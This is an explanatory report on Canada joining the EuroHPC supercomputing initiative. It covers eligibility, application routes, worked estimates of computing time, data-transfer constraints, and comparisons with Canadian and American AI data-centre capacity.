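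The 20% cap is the only percentage that the 2021 regulation sets for a type of user. The regulation leaves the Governing Board to divide time between science, industry and AI through its access rules and calls. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a guide from the Czech national supercomputing centre, shows separate routes for traditional supercomputing, for AI in science and EU-funded projects, and for AI in industry, with the last aimed at startups and smaller companies. The 2024 amendment adds that the AI factories' supercomputers should mainly be used to develop and test large AI models, so a physicist with a conventional simulation is less likely to get time on them than an AI startup.

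Two further rules could reduce the time left for ordinary applicants. The board can set aside time for projects that the EU considers strategic. The EU can also ask EuroHPC's director to grant direct access in an emergency, or for work it considers essential to its security and defence. In a January 2026 amendment, the Council of the European Union deleted a clause under which use of the machines was to "focus on civilian applications". The same amendment helps applicants by letting member states donate some of their own hours to the EU's share, primarily for startups and small companies.

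The regulation sets no minimum or maximum share of computing time for any country, so Canada's share depends on how many Canadians apply and how well they do. A country with many strong applications can win far more than an equal share. The board must monitor how much time each participating state receives, and it may respond by shifting time between types of activity or user, or by proposing help for countries whose researchers lack the skills to compete.

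### A worked example

Canadians' share of JUPITER's time can be estimated by multiplying the number of nodes by the 8,760 hours in a year, the fraction of time the machine is available, the EU's share, and the fraction of awards that go to Canadians.

| Step | Basis | Node-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes, all year | 5,884 × 8,760 | 51.5 million |
| Time actually available | 90% (assumption) | 46.4 million |
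| The EU's share | 50%, the legal maximum | 23.2 million |
| Canada's slice | 3% of awards (assumption) | about 696,000 |

The 3% is purely illustrative; an equal split among the 39 participating states would give each about 2.6%. With four superchips to a node, 696,000 node-hours is nearly 2.8 million superchip-hours, equivalent to about 320 superchips running continuously for a year. The result is proportional to the assumed share, so 1% of awards would give Canadians about 232,000 node-hours and 5% about 1.16 million.

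Arrhenius, a mid-range machine, has 1,528 superchips, and the EU can hold at most 35% of its computing time. Under the same two assumptions, Canadians would get about 126,000 superchip-hours a year on it, less than a twentieth of the figure for JUPITER.

The estimate treats the EU's share as a single pool of hours. 3% of all the hours could mean one very large award to a climate group or dozens of small ones, and the amount might vary from year to year.

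### The AI gigafactories

In the preamble to its January 2026 amendment, the Council of the European Union acknowledges that even the most advanced AI factories will be able to develop "mainly middle-range AI models". Its response is to plan gigafactories, each of which is to have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factories have now. Using JUPITER's 23,536 superchips as the baseline, that means roughly 70,000 to 95,000 chips. A gigafactory is also meant to run finished models for large numbers of users, which is difficult on supercomputers where jobs wait in a queue.

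UKTIN's *AI*, a British telecoms network's account of the negotiations on the amendment, quotes the Danish minister Christina Egelund as speaking of "up to five" gigafactories. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven. Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, reported that von der Leyen told a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November that they would cost about €30 billion. That averages a little over €4 billion each.

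Private investors are supposed to provide most of the €30 billion. The EU will pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, or buy computing time of the same value in advance. One or more participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. The consortium that builds the gigafactory pays the rest, along with all the running costs. If the whole €30 billion were for computing equipment and the EU paid the full 17%, the EU would contribute €5.1 billion, the states at least as much, and the consortia up to €19.8 billion. The EU's share is likely to be smaller, because some of the money will presumably go on buildings and power supply.

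Computing time is again divided in proportion to funding, so the EU will get at most 17% of a gigafactory's time, compared with up to half of JUPITER's. But 17% of a machine with three to four times as many chips equals 51% to 68% of JUPITER's chips. Each gigafactory could therefore add about as much public AI capacity as the EU's half of JUPITER, with newer chips.

Canadians will be able to apply for this public share, as they can on the supercomputers. Access will be free for public bodies and for small and fast-growing companies working on their own innovations. The board must also reserve some capacity for EU-funded research projects, which gives Canadian teams another reason to join European consortia.

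Most of the computing time will belong to the private consortia, however, and a Canadian company wanting to buy some faces more uncertainty. The contract for each gigafactory will set conditions for users from outside the EU. A public supervisory body, made up of the Commission and the states that helped to pay, must approve any access agreement with a non-EU organisation that might raise concerns about European security or autonomy. Canada's political closeness to the EU should help, but the amendment gives Canadian customers no automatic right to buy.

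Canadian companies may also invest by joining a consortium, though they cannot lead one from Canada. The rules favour companies from participating states, and EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* already lists a Canadian member, Nipun Vats. The EU can sign a "cooperation agreement" with a non-EU country, which would settle in advance whether companies controlled from that country may join consortia and use gigafactories. This could still help Canada, since individual calls may add their own security conditions.

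The Canadian government could also contribute money. The requirement to match the EU's contribution applies to "one or more Participating States", which need not be EU members. A state that contributes gets computing time in proportion to its payment, as well as votes on the public supervision of that gigafactory. If Canada paid for 5% of the computing equipment in a gigafactory with 80,000 chips, it would be entitled to the equivalent of 4,000 chips running all year, more than twelve times its share of JUPITER in the example above. Canada would hold those hours by contract, so its researchers would not have to compete for them with the rest of Europe.

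## How a Canadian researcher or company applies for computing time

To get time on a EuroHPC machine, applicants check that they are eligible, choose an access route, test their program, estimate how many hours it needs and submit an application. If reviewers approve it, they sign the computing centre's terms, run the work and report on it. A small company can get from application to first run in about a week. A university group with a large simulation should allow about eight months, including the tests.

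### Whether Canadians can already apply

Canadian researchers and companies can probably apply for EuroHPC computing time, although this is more certain for some machines than for others. Canada's association to Horizon Europe already qualified them for JUPITER and the other machines bought after 2020, and EuroHPC JU also tells applicants that organisations from participating states are eligible.

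The rules for the older machines are less clear. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* on AI factories, applicants qualify if they are in an EU member state, a participating state or a country that was associated to Horizon 2020. The 2021 regulation itself does not include being in a participating state as a ground for eligibility, so the Governing Board has presumably made an exception. The list of eligible countries that accompanies the FAQs omits Canada, but EuroHPC seems to have drawn it up before Canada joined.

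It is unclear whether Canadians can apply through the route called AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. In the same FAQs, EuroHPC opens it to applicants from member states and Horizon 2020 countries but does not mention participating states. The machines that EuroHPC JU (2025) names in the call are LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina, which all date back to the 2018 regulation. A strict reading excludes Canadians. The wording may just be old, but it would be safer for a Canadian group to get a written answer from EuroHPC before working for weeks on a proposal.

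Companies could apply first, because two of the industry routes have no deadlines. The routes for testing and developing code had deadlines on 1 November and 1 December, and AI for Science has one on 11 December. The last 2026 rounds for both large research routes took place before Canada joined, so their first rounds with Canada as a member should come in spring 2027.

The applicant must be an organisation established in an eligible country. A Canadian university or a company incorporated in Canada should qualify. A start-up incorporated in Delaware may not, even if all its staff are in Toronto, because its legal entity is American. This arrangement is common among companies with American investors. A foreign company's name on the employment contracts or the shareholders' agreement is a warning sign. A Canadian subsidiary could apply instead if it employs the people who will do the work.

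*EuroHPC JU Calls for Access & Peer-Review* (2023), by EuroHPC programme officer Meštrović, says the lead researcher's employment contract must run for more than three months after the award ends, which can rule out a postdoctoral researcher near the end of a contract. It also says that team members, like lead researchers, must belong to organisations in eligible countries. If EuroHPC still applies that rule, a Canadian group with a co-investigator at an American organisation could be ineligible.

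Eligibility for EuroHPC does not guarantee access to every machine. *EuroHPC Projects*, from CINECA, the Italian centre that operates Leonardo, warns that centres may further restrict who uses their systems, and leaves it to applicants to check. Canadians should ask the centre that runs a machine about nationality and export-control checks before choosing it.

### Routes for science

EuroHPC has five routes for research, two for preparation and three for the main work. The award sizes below come from IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), and most of the dates come from IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*. EuroHPC has generally kept a similar calendar each year.

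| Route | Purpose | Who may apply | Award, in node-hours | Duration | Deadlines in 2026 | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark Access | Test how well a program runs on many nodes | Researchers and developers | 200 to 2,500 | Up to 3 months | First of each month | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Development Access | Write, adapt and speed up code | Universities, companies, competence centres | 800 to 4,500 | Up to 12 months | First of each month | 2 to 3 weeks |
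| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Use or develop AI in research | Scientists, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 | 6 months | Six, the last on 11 December | 1 month |
| Regular Access | Large projects in any field | Universities, companies, public bodies | 20,000 to 1,800,000 | 12 months | 30 March, 4 September | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale Access | Projects too large for other routes | Universities, companies, public bodies | 100,000 to 3,000,000 | 12 months | 4 May, 19 October | 6 months |

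Calls close at 10:00 in central Europe, which is normally 4 a.m. in Montréal and 1 a.m. in Vancouver. Deadlines also change. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call* gives the spring deadline as 27 April, a week before the date in the table, so applicants should rely only on the call itself for the date.

Each machine has its own upper limit, and the limits on GPU machines are much lower. In IT4Innovations' table for Regular Access, awards can range from 25,000 to 220,000 node-hours on JUPITER's Booster and from 20,000 to 150,000 on the GPU part of LUMI.

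JUPITER may not be part of Regular Access. The EuroHPC JU (2025) version of the call covers only machines below exascale, and LUMI's *EuroHPC JU's Regular Access call open for European researchers*, which has the 2026 dates, does not list JUPITER either. JUPITER is part of Extreme Scale Access, where the smallest award is 100,000 node-hours and a decision takes half a year. Canadian groups with ordinary needs may therefore find that the one machine their government named is among the hardest to get time on for anything beyond a test.

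Those who want to try a quantum computer can apply through a separate pilot, which EuroHPC JU opened in June 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The pilot has monthly deadlines and is open to all kinds of users who want to test a method or collect performance data.

### Routes for companies

The AI factories have three separate application routes, open only to industry. They award time in GPU-hours (one graphics chip for one hour) instead of node-hours.

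| Route | Purpose | Who may apply | Award, in GPU-hours | Duration | Deadlines | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | First experiments | Start-ups, smaller companies, newcomers | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | None | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Medium-sized AI projects | Start-ups and smaller companies that know supercomputers | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | None | 4 working days |
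| Large Scale | Training and running large AI models | Companies with high-impact AI projects | 50,000 to 2,400,000 | 3, 6 or 12 months | Two a month | About 2 weeks |

EuroHPC handles Playground and Fast Lane applications in the order they arrive, without a competition, and checks them for eligibility and technical feasibility. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), Playground applicants need to submit only a brief application for a single machine, and the AI factory that runs the machine helps new users get started. Fast Lane applicants should already know how to use a supercomputer, but they still get expert support, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.

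For Large Scale, a group of industry experts judges each project on innovation and impact. Companies that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council skip this evaluation and have priority. Canadian companies will rarely if ever have this advantage, because the council is part of Pillar III of Horizon Europe and Canada is associated only to Pillar II.

EuroHPC reserves up to 30% of its computing time for these industrial routes. Only small and medium-sized companies can get this time free. The EU usually defines these as companies with fewer than 250 employees and either at most €50 million in annual turnover or at most €43 million in total assets. Companies under common ownership generally count together, so a 20-person firm in a large group doesn't qualify.

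Free computing time is a subsidy in kind, and EU law limits the aid that member states may give companies. Under the general exemption for small amounts, a member state can give one company up to €300,000 over three years without asking the Commission. At an illustrative price of €2.50 per GPU-hour, a full Fast Lane award would be worth €125,000 and the largest Large Scale award €6 million. The limit may not apply to time from the EU's own share, since no member state is giving it away. It could well apply to time from a host country's share, or to advice from an AI factory that the host country helps to fund. Before accepting a large award, a company should ask how the AI factory values the support it provides.

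### What suits three kinds of applicant

Regular Access is the best fit for a university climate group because it is open to all fields and gives a full year. The group would first use Benchmark Access to collect performance figures. If its model still runs only on CPUs, Development Access gives it up to a year to adapt the code to GPUs. Extreme Scale makes sense only for a simulation that smaller machines cannot handle, such as a global model fine enough to resolve individual storm clouds. If EuroHPC confirms that Canadians are eligible, a group that trains a neural network to imitate its climate model could apply through AI for Science and get a decision within a month. A university group cannot use the AI factories' industrial routes.

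Canadian climate scientists who work on Destination Earth, the EU's project to build a digital twin of the planet, might also be able to use EuroHPC machines without winning computing time of their own. McLauchlan reported that Canada will contribute to the project, and a list of decisions in EuroHPC JU's *Documents* shows that the board backed computing time for it in 2027 and 2028.

A start-up adapting an existing AI model should begin with Playground. Adaptation needs far less computing than training from scratch, and the company loses little by applying if the project fails. Fast Lane suits a company that needs more than 5,000 GPU-hours. Large Scale is worth the extra work only for a company that trains its own models or adapts very large ones. The research routes are slower and suit a start-up mainly when it already works with a university.

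A large company that is willing to publish its results can apply for free computing time through the industry track of Regular Access, which is intended for open research and development, but a company whose results are commercially sensitive will have to pay. For JUPITER, EuroHPC JU refers paying customers directly to the Jülich centre, so they negotiate the price and terms with the centre. EuroHPC also plans an industrial-grade supercomputer, but in November 2026 its board cancelled one tender for such a machine and approved the launch of another.

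A large company can also join a project funded by Horizon Europe, which would give it a claim to computing time under AI for Science, though the same doubt about Canada applies. Joining has become easier, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Horizon Europe* (2026). Canadians can now enter certain calls for proposals that the EU treats as sensitive, and the department runs a network of contact points for applicants.

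Some special competitions remain closed to Canadian companies of any size. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered a year's use of up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity to build a large AI model. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* specifies companies established in the EU and under EU control, so even a European subsidiary of a Canadian company would not qualify. The deadline was in April 2026, but later competitions may well use the same eligibility rules.

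### Testing the code

A program that runs efficiently on one node may not run efficiently on a hundred. Suppose a climate model takes 10 hours to simulate a month on 10 nodes, which uses 100 node-hours. On 100 nodes, it would ideally take one hour and use the same number of node-hours. If it takes two hours, it uses 200 node-hours and the efficiency is 50%, because the nodes spend half their time waiting for data from each other or for a step that only one of them can do.

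To find out how well its program scales, the group runs the same problem on 1, 2, 4, 8 nodes and so on, and records the time. If the run time stops falling as the group adds nodes, that is a sign of poor scaling. The group can then use fewer nodes for longer or rewrite the part of the program that causes the delay. EPICURE, a European support project, helps EuroHPC applicants with this for free.

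Benchmark Access is meant for these tests, and EuroHPC expects applicants to include the results in later proposals for Regular or Extreme Scale Access. It covers nearly every machine, including JUPITER and Arrhenius. Because demand is high, EuroHPC awards the time first come, first served from a monthly quota, and if someone submits several proposals in the same month, all but the first have to wait behind those of other applicants (EuroHPC JU, 2025). It is therefore better to apply early in the month than just before the deadline.

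Development Access works in much the same way, but JUPITER may not always be available. In one version of the 2026 call, EuroHPC JU (2025) listed JUPITER's Booster as "currently unavailable".

### Estimating the hours

A good first estimate, from a common rule of thumb, is that training an AI model with N parameters on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6 × N × D operations. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

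For a model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^22 operations

Each chip in JUPITER can in theory do nearly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a well-tuned training run might sustain 4 × 10^14. At that speed the job takes 1.05 × 10^8 chip-seconds, or about 29,200 chip-hours. Each node has four chips, so this is about 7,300 node-hours. Sixty-four chips would finish the job in about 19 days.

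The next table compares this job with the limits for each route, all converted to chip-hours at four chips per node.

| Route | Limits, in chip-hours | Does a job of 29,200 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | No, too large |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | Yes |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2,400,000 | No, too small |
| Benchmark Access | 800 to 10,000 | No, too large |
| Development Access | 3,200 to 18,000 | No, too large |
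| AI for Science | 80,000 to 360,000 | No, too small |
| Regular Access, JUPITER limits | 100,000 to 880,000 | No, too small |
| Extreme Scale Access | 400,000 or more | No, too small |

A start-up could have the job approved within four working days. A university team with the same job has no suitable route, because no research route covers requests between 4,500 and 20,000 node-hours. The team would need a bigger project, such as training three such models on different data, or one model on 3 trillion tokens (about 21,900 node-hours). Padding the request is a bad idea because reviewers look for waste, but a serious study usually involves several training runs anyway.

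The right application route can depend on the type of chip, so applicants should choose a machine first. Leonardo's older A100 chips would sustain perhaps 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, so the same job would take about 93,300 chip-hours, or 23,300 node-hours. On Leonardo, the university team would meet the minimum for AI for Science, but the start-up would exceed the Fast Lane limit and have to apply for Large Scale.

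The code's efficiency matters just as much. If the start-up's code sustained only 2 × 10^14 operations a second on the newer chips, the job would need 58,300 chip-hours and be too large for Fast Lane. The company should measure the code's speed in a short test and add a margin for crashes and repeated runs. With a 30% margin, the original job would need about 38,000 chip-hours, which is still within the limit.

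Adapting a model takes much less computing time. Adjusting all the parameters of the same model on 1 billion tokens of company documents takes about 29 chip-hours. At the same speed, a Playground award would cover about 170 billion tokens, so a start-up is more likely to run out of data or staff time than computing time.

For a climate model, where the formula doesn't apply, the group runs a benchmark to measure how many node-hours one simulated year takes, then multiplies by the number of years per run and the number of runs. If one simulated year takes 50 node-hours, ten 100-year runs take 50,000 node-hours in total, which is well within the range for Regular Access.

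### Writing the application and getting through review

An application for one of the larger research routes has two parts, an online form and a document called the "Project Scope and Plan". Applicants should download the template again for each round, since EuroHPC changes it. The submission website may also change. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* announced a move to a new platform, and in November 2026 the board approved a supplier for a new peer-review system.

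The University of Stuttgart warns its researchers that a proposal requires detailed knowledge of the program, including its algorithms and how well they run in parallel. For Extreme Scale, applicants also need a benchmark report with good results and must explain why a smaller machine won't do. For peer review, IT4Innovations advises applicants to explain what goes beyond current science, show that the software is ready, and tie the hours requested to scientific milestones. A request for 60,000 node-hours is easier to defend if it is broken down into ten runs of 6,000, each of which answers a stated question.

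Technical experts then check whether the program can run on the chosen machine and whether the estimate is realistic. For Benchmark and Development Access, this is the whole review. For the larger research routes, scientific experts also judge excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. For Regular Access, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals and recommends awards, which the Governing Board approves. AI for Science combines peer review with a first-come, first-served rule, so even if a proposal is good, the requested machine may already be full if it is submitted on the last day.

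Official waiting times are a little optimistic. EuroHPC promises Regular Access applicants computing time within four months of the deadline, but its calendar for the September 2025 round had projects starting on 15 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline. The following round was about on schedule, with a deadline of 30 March 2026 and a decision published on 27 July. In November EuroHPC published awards for an Extreme Scale round, presumably the spring one, in which case applicants waited more than six months.

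This suggests that a Canadian climate group starting now could run a benchmark in January 2027, submit a proposal in late March, receive a decision in July or August and start its first production run in the second half of August.

### The chances of success

EuroHPC's headline figures do not include a success rate for applications. In its five-year review, EuroHPC JU (2025) counted more than 145 million node-hours and some 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 node-hours per project. This average combines small tests with very large simulations, and CPU nodes with GPU nodes.

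The amounts of computing time available give a better idea of the competition. In late 2025, IT4Innovations listed these totals for Regular Access, apparently for a single round.

| Machine (GPU part) | Total node-hours | Smallest award | Largest award | Most awards possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 527,040 | 25,000 | 220,000 | 21 |
| Leonardo | 342,092 | 25,000 | 220,000 | 13 |
| LUMI | 309,181 | 20,000 | 150,000 | 15 |
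| MareNostrum 5 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 |

The last column assumes every project gets the minimum, so in practice there will be fewer winners. On MareNostrum 5, a single project could take all the available time. JUPITER's total equals only about 60 of its 5,884 nodes for a year, so most of the EU's share must be going to other routes or reserved projects, or be unallocated.

CPU time is easier to get. The same list includes 3.3 million node-hours on the CPU part of MareNostrum 5 and 1.3 million on LUMI's. A climate group whose model already runs well on CPUs may do better to apply for that time than to rewrite its code for the best-known machine. EuroHPC warns AI for Science applicants that parts of some machines may be unavailable because of high demand, and advises them to choose from what is left.

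### Signing the terms and moving the data

The successful applicant then deals with the computing centre. At Vega in Slovenia, the support team sends a confirmation and asks for a signed data protection agreement and an SSH public key, according to HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access*. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer. The user creates a pair of matching keys, sends the public one to the centre and keeps the private one secret.

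Some data cannot go to Europe. A hospital's research agreement may require patient records to stay in Canada, and Québec law requires an organisation to assess the privacy risks before it sends personal information outside the province. Removing names is not always enough, because a rare diagnosis and a postal code can identify someone. Restrictions usually appear in the ethics approval, which may name a storage location, or in the data licence, which may forbid copies abroad. A team should check these documents before it applies, because an award of computing time does not change the terms on which it holds the data. If the data must stay in Canada, a Canadian machine is the better choice. Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund* reported a call for health and life science companies that is open until 4 January 2027.

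Distance also makes it harder to move data. A steady connection of 1 gigabit a second can move a trillion tokens, stored at four bytes each (4 terabytes in total), in about nine hours. At that speed, a climate group would need 46 days to move 500 terabytes of results.

Real transfers can be much slower because of how computers confirm receipt. The sender transmits a limited amount of data, called the window, then waits for an acknowledgement. A round trip between Canada and Germany takes roughly a tenth of a second, so with a 4-megabyte window a single transfer can move at most 40 megabytes a second, however fast the cable is. At that rate, the 500 terabytes would take nearly five months. The sign of this problem is that transfers are fast to a nearby university but slow to Europe, at about the same rate every time. Larger windows and many parallel transfers help a lot. Analysing the results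 on the European machine and sending home only the summaries is often better still.

### Running the work and reporting on it

The user writes a short script that specifies the program, the number of nodes and the maximum running time, and submits it to the queue. Long jobs should save their state regularly, so that the user loses an hour's work rather than a week's if a node fails.

Teams often lose hours they could have used, because an award has a fixed end date and work is often slow at the start, while the team copies data and installs software. A start-up with 50,000 GPU-hours to use in three months has to keep about 23 GPUs running day and night. If it uses only 5,000 hours in the first month, it needs about 31 GPUs for the other two, when the queue may be long. The team should check its use against an even pace every week and, where the centre allows it, get the data and software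 ready before the start date. A longer award is safer where the team can choose the length.

All users agree to acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, present their results at events, and submit a final report. For Regular Access, the report is due within three months of the project's end, which probably explains why the lead researcher's contract has to run that long. Because free research time comes with a duty to publish, a university group and its industrial partner should agree on what to publish, and when, before the group applies. A partner that wants a patent will need to file for it before the results are published.

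## How much computing Canada gains and whether it depends less on the United States

EuroHPC membership gives Canadian researchers a useful but small addition to the computing Canada has or plans at home. Most of Canada's dependence on American technology remains, because the European machines run mainly on American chips and do not offer the commercial AI services that Canadians buy from American companies.

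### What Canada has at home

Canadian academics already use a national network of public supercomputers. The largest, at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, supports more than 24,000 researchers and industry partners, according to Education News Canada (2026). Ottawa has put nearly C$342 million into the Digital Research Alliance of Canada to expand processing power for researchers, Osman and Hemmadi reported in December 2025. No Canadian machine has yet ranked among the world's ten fastest.

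The federal government's main response is a plan that it first funded with C$2 billion in its 2024 budget. The federal industry department's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides the money between private data centres, public machines and subsidies for companies. The government has since added money to two of the items, so the sums below total almost C$2.8 billion.

| Programme | Federal money | What it pays for |
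|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | Up to C$700 million | Commercial AI data centres in Canada |
| AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program | About C$890 million | One large public AI supercomputer |
| Near-term expansion | Up to C$200 million | More capacity on existing public machines |
| AI Compute Access Fund | C$1 billion | Part of smaller companies' cloud bills |

The Access Fund matters most to companies now. It is open to firms incorporated in Canada that have fewer than 500 employees, develop AI products and have computing costs between C$100,000 and C$5 million. *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the government had committed more than C$118 million to 89 companies by 26 November 2026, an average of about C$1.3 million each.

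On the same day, the government changed the rates to favour Canadian suppliers. The fund now covers up to 80% of the bill from a Canadian-owned provider and up to 50% from any other. A company that buys C$1 million of computing therefore pays at least C$200,000 if the provider is Canadian-owned and at least C$500,000 if it is not. At the maximum rates, a Canadian-owned provider can charge two and a half times as much as a foreign one and still cost the customer no more.

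Private capacity is larger than anything in the public network. Boston Consulting Group estimates that Canada has 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity (Josh Scott, 2026, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*). In the November 2026 budget, the government promised to help Canadian AI companies get 500 megawatts of "sovereign" capacity through backstops and "offtake agreements", commitments to buy a data centre's output in advance. This addresses a financing problem, because builders need large purchase commitments before banks will lend, and they prefer established foreign customers to young Canadian companies with little cash. Sean Mullin, who helped design the federal strategy, told Scott that 500 megawatts would be a lot today but might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

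Some of the planned sites are very large, including a 1.2-gigawatt data centre that Bell wants to build in Saskatchewan. In May, the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it was working with TELUS, another telecoms company, on a proposed site in British Columbia. That project belongs to a separate initiative for sites of more than 100 megawatts, described in ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*. Researchers may get some of the capacity at these sites, but it is not free public computing of the kind EuroHPC offers.

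### The public AI supercomputer

The C$890 million programme is the closest Canadian equivalent to JUPITER. Applications opened on 15 April 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026), and closed on 1 June. Solomon told McLauchlan that the government would name the host "early in the new year".

The money covers design, construction and operation over seven fiscal years. ISED's *Program guide* requires the lead applicant to be a non-profit organisation or a post-secondary institution, although companies can join its consortium. The guide also normally caps operating expenses at 15% of the funding. The host must reserve part of the machine for industry and may charge companies for confidential work. All of this still depends on Parliament approving the money.

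In one known bid, SFU and Queen's University aim for a global top-10 machine at Queen's in Kingston, Ontario, and a top-25 machine at SFU, according to Education News Canada. LUMI was 11th in the November 2026 ranking with 380 petaflops, so a top-10 machine would have needed more than that. The threshold will probably be higher by the time the Queen's machine runs.

ISED has published no target for speed or number of chips, but the budget allows a rough estimate. If 15% goes on operations, about C$757 million remains. That would buy about 9,500 AI chips at an assumed C$80,000 each, including each chip's share of the servers, network, storage, power supply and cooling. If each is twice as fast as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that first shipped in 2022, the machine would match about 19,000 H100s. JUPITER, with 23,536 chips of the H100's generation, is a little larger. The price is the weakest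 assumption, and ISED warns applicants about recent steep increases in the price of advanced chips. Higher prices would mean a smaller machine, while money from provinces or partners could pay for a larger one.

Speed of delivery is one of the selection criteria. ISED wants "significant" service about 18 months after it signs the funding agreement. If it signs in spring 2027, Canadian users might start using the machine in autumn 2028.

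Solomon's willingness to let the finished machine join the European network suggests a softer position than in late 2025, when Canada was still weighing the EU's offer and The Logic reported his view that the Canadian supercomputer was for Canadian research and development first. The two positions are compatible, because Canada could share time on the machine without giving up control of it. The programme's rules require Canadian institutions to decide who uses the machine and for what, so Canada could not hand those decisions to EuroHPC's board. It could still offer European researchers some hours, perhaps in return for guaranteed hours on a European machine. That exchange would be better for Canadians than the right to compete for hours, but neither side has proposed terms.

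### Canada, Europe and the largest American sites

The three common measures for machines of this kind are speed on the TOP500 test, electrical power, and H100 equivalents. The research group Epoch AI defines one H100 equivalent as the peak performance of one H100 chip. H100 equivalents are the best of the three for AI because they account for differences between chips.

JUPITER is equivalent to about 23,500 H100 chips, and EuroHPC's other large machines add perhaps 17,000, for a total of around 40,000 with a wide margin of error. The 17,000 includes Arrhenius's 1,528 chips, about 2,000 H100 equivalents for DAEDALUS and 4,100 for MareNostrum 5, both estimated from measured speeds, and a third of an H100 for each of Leonardo's 13,824 older chips. LUMI's AMD chips account for the remaining 5,000 or so.

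Epoch AI assesses the American sites from satellite images and permits. In September 2026 it ranked Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, as the largest in operation, with 946 megawatts of IT power (the power available to the computing equipment). By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, was first at about 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene was third at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

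Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and its *AI data centers updates* gives Horinger 81,000 H100 equivalents. Together, these figures imply nearly 1.2 million H100 equivalents for Colossus 2, compared with the 1.4 million Epoch AI had earlier projected for 2026.

| Computing | Date | Power (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
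|---|---|---|---|
| Canadians' share of JUPITER, if they win 3% of awards | 2026 | 0.2 | 320 |
| Canada's planned public machine | About 2028 | Unknown | 19,000 (estimate) |
| All AI data centres in Canada | 2026 | 300 | Unknown |
| JUPITER | 2026 | 15.8 | 23,500 |
| EuroHPC's six largest machines | 2026 | Unknown | 40,000 (estimate) |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 946 | 1.2 million (estimate) |

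Measured by electrical power, Colossus 2 is about 60 times the size of JUPITER (946 ÷ 15.8), and New Carlisle is about 66 times its size. Measured in H100 equivalents, Colossus 2 is about 50 times the size of JUPITER and nearly 30 times the size of EuroHPC's six largest machines combined.

Power is a common measure because outsiders can estimate it from a site's substations and cooling plant, while companies rarely publish how many chips they have. Power also limits how many chips can run at once. But it is a poor guide to how much computing a site does. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because its Huawei chips do less work per watt. The ratio of 60 is also not a like-for-like comparison, because it sets the power Colossus 2 can draw against the power JUPITER drew during a test. Neither power nor computing capacity indicates who may use a machine.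 Canadian universities can apply for time on JUPITER but not on Colossus 2.

The gap between Canada's planned public machine and the largest computing sites is growing. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would grow about sixfold in the 18 months Canada has allowed for building its machine.

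### The case for joining

The 320 chips are a small gain, but they cost Canada little. At about C$4 per chip-hour, roughly the illustrative €2.50 used earlier for company awards, running 320 chips all year is worth C$11 million. Winning 3% of the EU's time on all six large machines would bring the total to at most 540 H100 equivalents, worth about C$19 million a year. Canada's main known cost is matching research grants, and that money goes to Canadian teams.

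Solomon's argument that membership means computing power "no one can build alone" is weaker. It is true of Iceland or Slovenia, but Canada evidently can build a large machine alone, since it is about to spend C$890 million on one that could come close to JUPITER's size. Canada cannot, however, own a dozen different machines alone. If Canadians are eligible to use the older EuroHPC machines, which is in doubt, a group with code for AMD chips can apply for LUMI, one with a conventional climate model can apply for CPU time in Barcelona, and a chemist can try a quantum computer in Poznań.

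A better argument for membership is that it gives Canadians access to computing sooner. A Canadian company that qualifies can apply now and start within days, and a university group could realistically start a large project in August 2027. The Canadian supercomputer will probably not be ready for another year after that. Membership also lets the people who will build it learn from centres that have done the same job. Ian Murray, the British digital minister, told The Logic that Europe was keen to exchange technical expertise with Canada. With 18 months to get a large machine running, the Canadian host could benefit more from that expertise than from the computing time.

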